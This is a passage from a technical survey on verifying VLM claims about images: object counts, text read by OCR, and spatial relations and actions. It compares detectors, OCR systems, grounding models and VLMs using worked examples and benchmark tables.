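The colour measured inside a mask can also be misleading. The average colour of a red-and-white striped shirt is pink, and the pixels inside the mask of a glass vase partly show the wall behind it. Colour alone is also weak evidence of material, because grey plastic and grey metal can have the same pixel values.

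### Counting by boxes

Suppose a verifier is checking "There are three dogs", and the detector returns four boxes for the two dogs in the street photo, with these invented scores:

| Score | What the box contains |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | The dog in front |
| 0.41 | The dog partly hidden behind it |
| 0.36 | Both dogs together |
| 0.28 | The front dog's head |

The count then depends on the threshold:

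| Threshold | Dogs counted | Verdict on "three dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | Rejected |
| 0.40 | 2 | Rejected |
| 0.35 | 3 | Accepted |
| 0.25 | 4 | Rejected |

All four thresholds support "There is a dog", but only a threshold between 0.36 and 0.41 gives the right count. The verdict can also be right for the wrong reason, as it is at 0.45 and 0.25. Even when the total is correct, a missed dog and a duplicate box may have cancelled out, so it is worth inspecting the boxes as well as the count.

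Many detectors remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, then repeats with the remaining boxes. With a limit of 0.5, it would count two dogs as one if their boxes were the same size and one was shifted sideways by less than a third of its width. A higher limit keeps both dogs but also more duplicates. A box around the front dog's head would probably survive either way, because it is much smaller than the box around the whole dog and so has a low IoU with it.

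Crowds make an exact count much harder. If a detector had an independent 90% chance of finding each object and never returned a false box, it would count two objects correctly 81% of the time, ten objects 35% of the time and twenty objects 12% of the time. In a real crowd, people also hide one another, so the chance of finding each person is usually lower.

The unit being counted may be unclear. For example, a detector may box a bunch of bananas once while the description counts each banana. Woodpecker's large gain on MME's count questions shows that detector boxes can correct an early VLM's counts, but newer VLMs are a stronger baseline.

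### Counting models and VLMs

Dedicated counting models are an alternative to general detectors. Some locate each object. Others estimate the total without separate boxes, an approach that suits crowds but leaves less to inspect. According to *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), traditional counters are highly accurate but work only for specific categories, such as people or cars. Newer ones accept a text query.

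*Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mi and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these newer counters with four VLMs. The table gives results for real photos from the FSC-147 dataset and for SolidCount, a set of computer-generated scenes with 8 to 40 simple shapes. The average error is how many objects the counts were off by on average, and each VLM's result is for its best prompt.

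| System | Photos, exact count | Photos, average error | Synthetic, exact count | Synthetic, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 2.43 | 80% | 0.41 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 21% | 3.39 | 61% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 3.46 | 21% | 2.07 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23% | 3.66 | 30% | 1.67 |
| T2ICount (counter) | 38% | 3.66 | 3% | 67.53 |
| TFOC (counter) | 14% | 7.78 | 3% | 192.05 |
| PseCo (counter) | 1% | 31.77 | 6% | 253.85 |

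Gemini was the most accurate, but on photos T2ICount gave the exact count more often than the other three VLMs did. All three counters failed on the synthetic scenes, especially on a checkerboard background, where they counted the squares. The test was somewhat unfair to them because their query, "geometric shapes", also describes the squares. But PseCo was also off by about 101 objects on average on plain grey fabric, so the checkerboard was not the only problem.

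On FSC-147, error grew faster with the number of objects for VLMs than for counters. Each extra object added 0.24 to 0.32 to a VLM's average error and 0.10 to 0.23 to a counter's. Counters can still be inaccurate, as PseCo's overall error shows. Hou and colleagues did not test a general open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO, so their results don't show how simply counting a detector's boxes compares.

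Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine VLMs, most of them newer, but no detectors or counters. These are the exact-count rates for six of them when asked for just a number:

| VLM | Photos with 2–10 objects | Photos with 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 12.0% |
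| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58.9% | 14.0% |

With 61 to 80 objects, even the strongest VLMs gave the exact count only about 20% of the time. But both Gemini models in the table scored roughly 80% or higher on plain images with up to about 150 black dots. Their main difficulty in photos is therefore probably finding and separating the objects, which detectors also struggle with.

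To see where the counts went wrong, Jia and colleagues had the VLMs place a numbered tag on each object. In the crowded photos, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 28.7 of every 100 objects untagged and added only 1.8 duplicate tags. Splitting photos into overlapping tiles did not solve the problem. With tiling, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, counted correctly in only 3% of the crowded photos, partly because it counted objects on the tile borders twice. A detector run on tiles could also count these objects twice.

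*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that VLMs counted less accurately when an image contained two or three types of object. A detector can search for each type separately, which should help verify a claim that there are three dogs in a street full of people, as long as it doesn't confuse the types.

For large counts, requiring an exact match would reject many true claims. T2ICount was exactly right on 38% of the photos in Hou and colleagues' test, so this rule would have rejected a correct count on the other 62%. Allowing a margin based on the counter's usual error would accept more true claims, but also false ones that are off by only a few objects.

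## Text in images

A claim such as "The sign reads 'BREWERY'" quotes the characters that should be in the image, so a program can check it by comparing two strings. The check has three steps:

1. An OCR system locates and transcribes the writing in the image. If the claim is about a sign, the program keeps only the text inside the sign's box.
2. The program normalises the transcription and the quotation, for example by converting both to capitals and removing extra spaces.
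3. The program compares the two strings and gives a verdict.

For the street photo, the program compares "BAKERY" with "BREWERY" and rejects the claim. If a claim quotes only part of a longer sign, the program has to search the transcription for the quotation.

Normalisation should remove differences in format but not in content. A scoring rule in *RuCL* (2026), a method for training VLMs to reason, ignores case, a missing full stop and the choice of separator, so "1,000" matches "1000". It fails an answer that changes 2024 to 2023, flips a minus sign or rounds 19.5 to 20.

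Removing all punctuation discards too much, because "$19.99" and "$1,999" both become "1999". The standard accuracy measure for scene text (writing on signs, packaging and other objects) removes all punctuation, according to Zhang (2026) in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* A high published accuracy therefore doesn't show that a system reads decimal points correctly.

### When one character matters

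The edit distance between two strings, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning "BREWERY" into "BAKERY" takes three edits: replace R with A, replace the first E with K, and delete W. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a normalised similarity:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

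For "BREWERY" and "BAKERY" this is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. Identical strings score 1.

OCR systems make small mistakes, so a program may accept any quotation with a similarity above, say, 0.8. This is called fuzzy matching. It fails on the following pair of cases, each with one wrong character out of six:

| In the photo | OCR output | Claim | Similarity | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSED | CLOSE0 | CLOSED | 0.83 | Accept |
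| $19.99 | $19.99 | $18.99 | 0.83 | Reject |

In the first case, the claim is true and the OCR system has confused a D with a zero. In the second, the OCR output is correct and the claim gives the wrong price. The similarity is the same in both cases, so no similarity threshold can separate them.

Other errors in numbers produce even higher similarity scores. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of 1,250.00 becoming 12,500.00. Without the commas, the two amounts have a similarity of 0.88, although one is ten times the other. A 60-character quotation with one wrong digit still has a similarity of 0.98.

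Numbers therefore need a separate rule. The program can extract every number from both strings, normalise the formatting without changing any values, and require an exact match. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) scores transcriptions of clinical reports by the share of numbers that the system reproduces exactly.

If a claim has to match the extracted text exactly, a single misread digit is enough to reject it even when it is true. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a benchmark of financial documents, found that digits, decimal points, signs and units were the most error-prone parts of the text. One strong OCR system, MinerU2.5, scored only 54.05% on monetary units. When a digit doesn't match, it is better to read that part of the image again, preferably with a different system, than to rewrite the claim based on the mismatch alone.

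Fuzzy matching is safer for words, though a single letter can still matter. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, compare "strategicallv", which any reader can correct, with "ACFD" in place of "AGFD", which silently changes the name of an agency. With a list of lookalike characters, such as D, O and 0, the program could accept "CLOSE0" as "CLOSED", but it would have to ignore the list for product codes and number plates.

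Nguyen and Zang's own solution is to weight the edits. The usual character error rate is the number of edits, q, divided by the length of the correct text, m. They have a language model rate the severity of each edit from 0 (cosmetic) to 1 (reads perfectly but is false), and use the sum of the ratings in place of q:

weighted error rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) ÷ m

They then showed people pairs of transcriptions that the weighted and unweighted rates had ranked in opposite order. English readers agreed with the weighted rate on 71% of pairs and with an ordinary rate computed after normalisation on 58%. The figures were 78% and 60% for Chinese, but nearly equal for Vietnamese (79% and 80%). The readers judged transcriptions, not claims. A verifier could use the same kind of rating to decide which mismatches to ignore, but a language model given only the two strings can't determine whether the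 OCR system or the claim is wrong.

### Words that a VLM expects to see

A model judge can also read a sign, without any string matching. The main argument for OCR is that a VLM may report a likely word where the image shows a misspelling or a meaningless string. If the VLM that wrote the claim made this error, a similar judge may well repeat it and confirm the claim. The judge also has the claim in its prompt, which makes the error even more likely, whereas an OCR system transcribes the image without being given the claim.

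Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited photos so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa". VLMs still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". To measure the problem, the researchers built TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,730 samples from public collections of scene text. They chose samples with isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings, and asked models either to transcribe the text or to answer a question that depends on it. The scores are F1:

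| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.3 |
| People | 96.8 |

Expectation may explain the very large gap between VLMs and people, but so may the low contrast, unusual fonts or partly hidden text in many of the photos. The comparison includes no dedicated OCR system, so it doesn't show whether one would do better. Another result suggests that finding the text is part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues used a separate text detector to direct another VLM, Mini-Monkey, to the right regions, its score rose from 46.5 to 50.4.

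In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of expectation by making every character legible. They altered about 5% of the characters in 500 English web texts and printed the results as clean pages. In one version, they scrambled the inner letters of some words, so "standard" became "sdanartd", which a faithful system should transcribe as printed. The table shows how often systems got the scrambled words wrong, and how many of those errors restored the original word.

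| System | Type | Scrambled words misread | Errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 0.69% | 0% |
| docTR | Conventional OCR | 0.80% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | VLM built for OCR | 1.15% | 16.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | VLM built for OCR | 4.81% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General VLM | 0.60% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General VLM | 3.37% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 3.95% | 31.3% |
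| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 10.40% | 46.4% |

Most VLMs restored some of the scrambled words on these pages, while conventional OCR restored none. The effect was small, though, as even olmOCR restored fewer than 3% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash was as faithful to the text as the conventional systems.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tested something closer to a verifier's usual task, which is to ask about one short piece of text. They highlighted a single word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model transcribed 96.4% of normal words correctly but only 69.2% of scrambled ones. It restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases, and most of its other errors were near misses. Restoration was most common for words of four to six letters, at 8% to 10%, and never occurred for words of eight or more letters. These percentages are rough because each length group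 had only 50 to 90 words, but the pattern is relevant to reading signs, since most contain short words.

Telling a VLM not to correct anything helps somewhat. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-4B made about half as many extra errors from scrambling, but its word error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Fuzzy matching can hide a misspelling that OCR read correctly. Suppose a VLM claims a sign reads "MOTEL" and an OCR system correctly returns "MMOTEL". The similarity is 0.83, so a program with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the false claim. To catch the VLM's silent correction, the program has to flag even one extra letter and then check whether it is in the image.

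### Where OCR goes wrong

Some OCR systems also favour familiar words. In many OCR systems, the recogniser, which turns a cropped image into characters, predicts one letter at a time, using the earlier letters to help predict the next. Training on real words therefore teaches it common spellings as well as letter shapes.

Zhang tested nine specialist English text recognisers on six standard benchmarks, where overall accuracy was between 89% and 97%. He grouped the test words by their rarity and the rarity of their three-letter sequences. Accuracy was 10 to 18 points lower on rare words with rare sequences than on words in the middle of both scales. A typical error was reading the misspelling "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES". One of the nine recognisers, MAERec, is the tool UNIHD uses for scene text, which is one of the types of claim where UNIHD's tools helped most.

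Making the recogniser larger did not help. One model scored 86.9% on the rare group, and a version with six times as many parameters scored 86.5%. SVTRv2, which does not feed earlier letters back into its predictions, scored 2.5 points higher than a comparable model that does. The recognisers' confidence is a poor way to spot errors, since Zhang found that they were more confident in their wrong answers on rare words than in their wrong answers on ordinary words. He left out strings with digits, so the results don't cover prices or product codes.

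Difficult lettering lowers accuracy further. SVTRv2 reads about 96% of words correctly on the six standard benchmarks but 86.1% on Union14M, a harder set that includes curved, tilted and artistic text. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) raised the best result on that set to 87.6% with a new image encoder. A model with that accuracy misreads roughly one word in eight, so a verifier that requires an exact match would reject many true claims about shop signs.

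Blur, poor handwriting and obstructions can make text unreadable. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) tests whether VLMs reading damaged documents mark uncertain characters instead of guessing. A verifier needs the same option. If a lamp post hides the middle of a "BAKERY" sign, the right verdict on a claim about the sign's text may be "unreadable" rather than "false".

Reading order is a separate problem. Suppose two signs stand side by side, one reading "NO PARKING" and the other "FREE ENTRY", with each word on its own line. A program that joins the text straight across both signs gets "NO FREE PARKING ENTRY", which contains the false quotation "FREE PARKING". The program has to group the text by sign before joining it. Character scores may not reveal such errors. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) notes that a system can transcribe every character correctly and still scramble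 the columns. On a menu, the same mistake could match a price to the wrong dish.

### Claims about what the text means

The claim "The sign forbids parking" doesn't quote the sign, so it can't be checked by comparing it with the OCR output as a string. If the OCR system returns "NO PARKING 8AM–6PM", a person or model still has to work out that the sign forbids parking at noon but not at midnight. A language model can do this from the transcription, and a person can then see whether an error came from the transcription or from its interpretation.

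An OCR transcription may leave out some of the evidence. A sign can forbid parking with a crossed-out letter P, but OCR might return only "P", which suggests that parking is allowed. An arrow can limit the ban to one side of the street, and a sticker can cover part of the notice. In such cases, the interpreting model needs the image as well as the text, as in UNIHD, so the check depends partly on the model's judgement.

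### Whether dedicated OCR still has an advantage

Some OCR systems are now VLMs themselves. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) counts five families in current use: toolkits of specialised models, VLMs built for documents, hybrids, general VLMs and commercial services. VLMs built for OCR may not be very independent of general ones. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input, in several OCR models and the general models they came from. For each task, 17 to 20 of the 20 heads most important for reading were the same before and after specialisation. A judge and an OCR system from the same VLM family could therefore share reading errors.

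Traditional OCR engines such as Tesseract are no longer more accurate than vision-language models (VLMs) on clean text. On Lee and colleagues' English pages, before any alterations, Tesseract had a word error rate of 0.31%, compared with 0.22% for the general VLM Qwen3.5-4B and 0.14% for LightOnOCR-2-1B, a small VLM built for OCR. On Korean, Tesseract got 40.1% of words wrong, while Gemini 3 Flash got 4.9% wrong.

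Training on the right material can matter more than the type of system. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested two conventional systems and five VLMs on old printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Kraken, which was trained on similar books, had the lowest character error rate on the Arabic scans, at 3.1%, and tied for the lowest on the Greek ones, at 4.1%. Tesseract, the other conventional system, had the highest on Arabic, at 24.6%. However, the type of system did matter when the researchers printed text with altered characters. The error rate rose by 2.5 to 6.1 points for the conventional systems and by 10.6 to 42.5 points for the VLMs.

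The same difference appears when systems extract product codes from real documents. Lee and colleagues tested this with ten-character codes such as "B0CNSR37BD" in 150 documents. VLMs that read the page images and picked out the codes themselves had a median F1 of 68.6%. When OCR systems transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes from the text, the median was 93.5%. This gap overstates the advantage of OCR, because the VLMs that worked alone were small open models with at most about four billion parameters, much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two best OCR systems, MinerU2.5-Pro and LightOnOCR-2-1B, were also VLMs.

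Conventional OCR thus keeps an advantage over most VLMs on codes, misspellings and other strings that a language model would not predict, although Gemini 3 Flash, a general VLM, matched it on clean pages. None of these experiments compares current VLMs with dedicated OCR on misleading text in street photos. The gap could be narrower there because OCR recognisers are also biased towards familiar words.

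## Relations and actions

A relation claim such as "The dogs are beside the man" is about two things at once. So are many action claims, since eating involves food and reading involves something to read. Finding both objects is a start, but it often leaves the claim open:

1. A detector reports labels, boxes and scores, and nothing else.
2. Two photos can have the same objects in the same boxes while the relation between the objects differs.
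3. A rule that uses only labels and boxes must return the same verdict for both photos.
4. If the claim is true of one photo and false of the other, one of those verdicts is wrong.

Suppose in one photo a man holds an open umbrella in front of him. In another, the umbrella stands in a heavy base and the man is behind it with his hands in his pockets. In both photos the detector returns the box (300, 150, 500, 800) for "man" and (250, 100, 550, 600) for "umbrella" (left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels). "The man is holding the umbrella" is true only of the first photo. The evidence is in a few pixels around his hand, inside the boxes, but the coordinates don't record what those pixels show. The detection scores don't help either, since each concerns only one of the two objects.

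A program could still guess that a person close to an umbrella is holding it, and that guess might be right most of the time. But it would be wrong for the umbrella in its base, and a VLM that reports the most likely action would make the same mistake.

Boxes are more useful for ruling relations out than for confirming them. If there is no umbrella in the image, nobody is holding one, although a detector that finds no umbrella may have missed it. If a wide gap separates a man's box from an umbrella's, the two are not touching, provided that each box encloses the whole object. If the boxes overlap, the man and the umbrella may or may not be touching.

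### Comparing centres

Premise 2 does not hold for every relation. Whether one object is to the left of another in the image depends on where they are, and boxes record that. T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for image generators, uses this to check pictures made from prompts such as "a girl on the left of a horse". Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-CompBench++*, an extended version, give the rule. For box centres (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), with y measured from the top of the image:

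- The first object is left of the second if x₁ < x₂, |x₁ − x₂| > |y₁ − y₂| and the IoU of the boxes is below 0.1.
- The first object is above the second if y₁ < y₂, |y₁ − y₂| > |x₁ − x₂| and the IoU is below 0.1.

The rule sets no minimum distance, so a verifier should add a margin and return "uncertain" when the centres are closer than that. With an image 1,000 pixels wide and a margin of 50 pixels, three invented pairs of boxes give these results:

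| Objects | Boxes | Centres | Horizontal and vertical distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, dog | (100, 200, 300, 800), (420, 600, 640, 800) | (200, 500), (530, 700) | 330, 200 | Man left of dog |
| Sign, door | (400, 100, 600, 180), (430, 220, 570, 700) | (500, 140), (500, 460) | 0, 320 | Sign above door |
| Lamp, man | (20, 60, 80, 140), (100, 200, 300, 800) | (50, 100), (200, 500) | 150, 400 | Lamp above man |

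The lamp is also to the left of the man, but the rule accepts only the direction with the larger distance. That is reasonable for testing whether a generator followed a layout instruction. A verifier of descriptions that used the same rule would reject the true claim that the lamp is to the left of the man, so it should drop the comparison of distances and keep the margin.

A verifier should score an object's position separately from its existence. According to *InfSplign* (2025), T2I-CompBench's score is a weighted combination of the position result and both objects' detection scores, so a well-placed object can lose points because the detector detected it with low confidence. VISOR, which also compares object centres, includes a measure that scores position only in images where both objects appear (*Why Settle for Mid*, 2025).

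Huang and colleagues compared their rule with people's ratings of generated images using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree (0 means no relation and 1 means identical order). For relations such as "left of" and "next to", the rule scored 0.48 and GPT-4V scored 0.35. The rule's agreement with people is only moderate, and its score reflects the detector's errors as well as its own.

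The geometry of detected boxes also gives some warning of a VLM's mistakes. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (Imran and Lee, 2026) combines four signals: how well the VLM's answer agrees with the detected coordinates, how much the boxes overlap, the quality of the detections and the VLM's own uncertainty. The combined score separated right answers from wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 67.4% for BLIP-2 and 58.3% for CLIP, where 50% is chance. Both models are old and were right about basic directions only 54% and 49% of the time, respectively.

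### Where the rule fails

Very large objects are a problem because an object's edges can be far from its centre. Suppose a wall fills the box (0, 200, 1000, 700) and a bicycle leaning against it has the box (200, 450, 360, 650). The centres are (500, 450) and (280, 550), so the bicycle's centre is 220 pixels to the left and only 100 pixels lower. The IoU is 0.06 because the bicycle is much smaller than the wall. The rule therefore places the bicycle to the left of the wall, when it is in front of it. Comparing edges would avoid this error, since the bicycle's right edge is well past the wall's left edge.

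Claims that depend on the viewpoint of a person in the picture are harder to check. In the first row of the table, the dog is on the right side of the image. If the man faces the camera, the dog is on his left, and if he faces away, it is on his right. "The dog is on the man's left" can therefore be true or false with the same boxes. A verifier needs to know which way he is facing and whether the claim uses his viewpoint or the viewer's.

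A 2D bounding box doesn't record depth, so a tree behind a man and a tree in front of him can have the same box. Vertical position in the image is only a rough guide to distance. In a photo taken at eye level, the more distant object is often higher, but a hanging lamp close to the camera can appear above objects much farther away.

### Estimating depth

A depth estimation model supplies the depth information that bounding boxes lack by estimating each pixel's distance from the camera. Huang and colleagues count one object as in front of another if its average depth value indicates that it is nearer and the IoU of the two objects' boxes is above 0.5. The depth model needs no list of object types, but the detector still has to find both objects. The benchmark covers only "in front of", "behind" and "hidden by".

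The overlap condition rules out many ordinary cases. If a cat with a 100-by-100-pixel box sits in front of a house with an 800-by-600-pixel box, their IoU is about 0.02, so the rule can't accept the claim. Without the condition, though, the rule would accept a cat that is nearer to the camera but far off to one side. Averaging depth over a box would mix the object with its background, so masks are a better choice.

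Agreement with people was lower for depth (Kendall's tau of 0.31) than for directions in the image. Part of the difficulty is that "in front of" can be relative to the person or to the camera. If a man faces away from the camera, a dog farther down the street is in front of him, but a depth map places it behind him.

### Interaction detectors and scene graphs

Human-object interaction detectors are trained to recognise actions from pixels. They return a box for a person, a box for an object and a verb, such as "hold". This information distinguishes the two umbrella photos.

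A human-object interaction detector can confirm an action only if the verb is in its training labels. HICO-DET, a standard dataset for these detectors, combines 117 verbs with 80 object types into 600 interactions, 138 of which have fewer than 10 examples, according to *No More Sibling Rivalry* (2025). Its object types come from COCO and don't include newspapers, so a detector limited to them could not confirm that the man in the street photo is reading one. SWiG-HOI is broader, with 406 actions and 1,000 object types. *HOID-R1* (2025) reports that nearly 1,800 of the roughly 5,500 interactions in SWiG-HOI's test set do not occur in its training set.

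The best of these detectors score below 50% mAP on HICO-DET, partly because its labels omit some valid answers. In an example from *CrossHOI-Bench* (Lei, Wang and Tan, 2025), a person on the steps of an aeroplane could be boarding or leaving, but the dataset accepts only one answer. CrossHOI-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about 1,274 HICO-DET images, each with four options and sometimes several right answers. It leaves out easy scenes and adds wrong options such as the actions of people nearby. An exact answer includes every right option and no wrong ones. For interaction detectors, options that appeared among the top five predictions counted as chosen.

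| System | Exact answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLa (interaction detector) | 19.8% | 74.3% | 52.2% |
| CMD-SE (interaction detector) | 20.3% | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| InternVL3-38B (VLM) | 20.3% | 84.7% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (VLM) | 26.1% | 75.0% | 52.0% |
| InternVL3-38B, given the person's box | 35.6% | 81.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, given the person's box | 35.0% | 75.3% | 66.6% |

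In the first four rows, the system also had to find the person. Both kinds of system missed about half or more of the correct actions, so the absence of "hold" from the output is weak evidence that nobody is holding anything. The VLMs improved considerably when they were given the person's box, which suggests using a detector to locate the person and a VLM to judge what that person is doing.

VLMs and interaction detectors also made different errors. VLMs often named one action and left out another, for example reporting that someone was jumping on a surfboard but not that they were holding it. In 20% to 25% of their wrong answers, VLMs attributed a nearby person's action to the person in question. Interaction detectors were better at recognising several actions at once, but their accuracy dropped on a test of interactions between people, most of which were not in their training labels.

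Scene-graph models extend the idea to pairs of objects by turning an image into a list of triplets, such as (bicycle, leaning against, wall), which a program can compare with the claims in a response. *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) extracts triplets of the same form from VLMs' responses and reports that relation hallucinations are an even more serious problem than object hallucinations.

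A scene-graph model trained on a fixed list of relations has the same limitation as an interaction detector, and synonyms make it worse. If the graph contains "on" and the claim says "leaning against", a program still has to decide whether they conflict. The labels are also imperfect. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the *Reefknot* benchmark from Visual Genome, a dataset of human-annotated objects and relations, but first had to filter out triplets with wrong relations or noisy descriptions. They tested only VLMs, so their results don't show how accurately a model can predict a scene graph.

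### Grounding a whole phrase

Grounding means linking a phrase to the image region it describes. Instead of searching for "man" and "umbrella" separately, a verifier can use a grounding model to search for "the man holding the umbrella" and treat a failure to find him as evidence against the claim. The verifier is then not limited to a fixed list of verbs, but the model must be able to return no region when nothing in the image matches the phrase.

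GSVA, a segmentation model that takes whole phrases and can reject them, rejected about 62% to 66% of the false references in a dataset of simple phrases, but less than 1% of longer descriptions with a wrong detail. Given "the man holding the umbrella", such a model would probably mark any man near an umbrella.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing: Rich-Context Hallucination Detection for MLLMs via Backward Visual Grounding*, trained a model to refuse more often. (Their paper is unrelated to the similarly titled one on damaged documents.) Their system, VBackChecker, checks a description of an object together with its context:

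1. A program turns the description into a request to segment the object, such as a shield "located below the crown emblem on the street sign".
2. A VLM with seven billion parameters reads the request and the image, and outputs one of two special markers, for "segment" or "reject".
3. After "segment", a second network uses the marker's vector to draw a mask, and the description counts as true.
4. After "reject", the VLM writes a reason. In one example, it explained that a tree was visible through the columns on the left, not on the right.

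To make the training data, Guo and colleagues used detection and segmentation tools to find objects, and a larger VLM to describe them and insert errors into the descriptions. The final set has 300,000 true descriptions and 500,000 false ones. Without this data, the system rejected only 2.3% of false descriptions in their test. Learning to draw masks also raised overall accuracy from 57.3% to 62.5%.

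The test set contains 3,000 descriptions by 18 VLMs, which three people labelled. Relation errors make up 14.8% of the hallucinations.

| Verifier | True descriptions accepted | False descriptions rejected | Relation errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSVA-7B | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.9% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| FaithScore | 44.6% | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 81.6% | 53.8% | 39.2% |
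| VBackChecker | 60.9% | 64.1% | 64.9% |

VBackChecker caught far more relation errors than GPT-4o did, but it also rejected 39% of the true descriptions. LLaVA-OneVision caught 98.5% of the errors, but this result is not useful because it rejected nearly every description. FaithScore, which splits a description into small claims and asks a VLM about each one, also tended to reject too many true descriptions. If one description in five were false, VBackChecker would reject about 13 false descriptions and 31 true ones out of every 100 it checked.

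The mask is also weaker evidence for a relation than it looks, because the correct masks for "the man holding the umbrella" and "the man standing behind the umbrella" both cover the man. A person can use the mask to check that VBackChecker picked the right man, but the VLM inside the system judges whether he is holding the umbrella, so VBackChecker is partly a model judge.

### How VLMs do on relation benchmarks

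Model judges are not necessarily reliable where the tools are weak. Reefknot has 21,880 questions about 11,084 images, divided into spatial relations, such as "on" and "behind", and relations that involve an action or state, such as "eating". *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a subset of Reefknot. The table converts the hallucination rates from 2024 to accuracy, and the comparison is rough because the questions are not all the same.

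| Reefknot questions | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, yes/no | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| Spatial, multiple choice | 59.1% | 74.1% |
| Action, yes/no | 73.7% | 80.6% |
| Action, multiple choice | 88.5% | 95.4% |

The yes/no questions are closer to a verifier's task, and guessing would score 50% on the full benchmark. GPT-5.1 was wrong about more than a quarter of the claims on spatial relations. Actions were easier than spatial relations in both years. Zheng and colleagues suggest that captions used in training often mention what people are doing and leave out positions that seem obvious.

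Shin and colleagues also used R-Bench and MMRel. R-Bench has 11,651 questions, according to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025). Its developers explain in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) that they took images from nocaps, a captioning dataset, because VLMs may have seen COCO and Visual Genome images in training. MMRel covers spatial, action and comparative relations in real and generated images, as *ChainMPQ* (2025) describes. These are the accuracies on yes/no questions:

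| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot | 76.6% | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| R-Bench | 80.2% | 76.0% | 79.7% |
| MMRel | 89.8% | 90.9% | 64.0% |
| MMRel, images turned 90° clockwise | 58.8% | 53.3% | 30.5% |

The R-Bench scores are less impressive than they seem. A small VLM, DeepSeek-Janus, scored 64.66% whether the images were upright or turned to either side, probably because it gave the same answer to almost every question. The large drop on turned MMRel images is harder to interpret, since "left of" can correctly describe the turned image and still count as wrong. The centre rule would also fail on those images. Shin and colleagues found that a small model identified the rotation of more than 99% of Reefknot images, so a program can turn a photo upright before either kind of check.

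These models are older than some of the VLMs in the counting tests, and newer ones may do better. Smaller VLMs can be much worse, mainly because they agree too readily. *RECAP* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on true and false spatial claims. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 22% to 27% of the false ones, depending on the dataset, while InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 67% to 86%.

RECAP reduces this bias by also asking the same VLM about the opposite relation. Suppose the VLM's preference for "yes" over "no" is 1.2 for "The dog is left of the man" and 1.8 for "The dog is right of the man" (invented values). The evidence for the first claim is then 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, so a "yes" to it is suspect. Liu and colleagues withheld the most doubtful fifth of the answers. Among the false claims about ordinary photos that still received an answer, LLaVA-1.5 accepted 72.5% when the VLM's confidence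 alone determined which answers to withhold, and 54.6% with RECAP. The share fell from 94.6% to 80.2% for InternVL3.5 and from 16.8% to 14.8% for Qwen3-VL.

Depth was again the exception. When Liu and colleagues set the method up on other relations and then applied it to "in front of" and "behind", InternVL3.5 still accepted 93.1% of the false claims it answered. The share Qwen3-VL accepted rose from 11.1% to 15.4%, although it also answered more questions. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to viewpoint, hidden parts and differences in scale, which make the VLM's answers about both the claim and its opposite less reliable.

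## Training on detectors' verdicts

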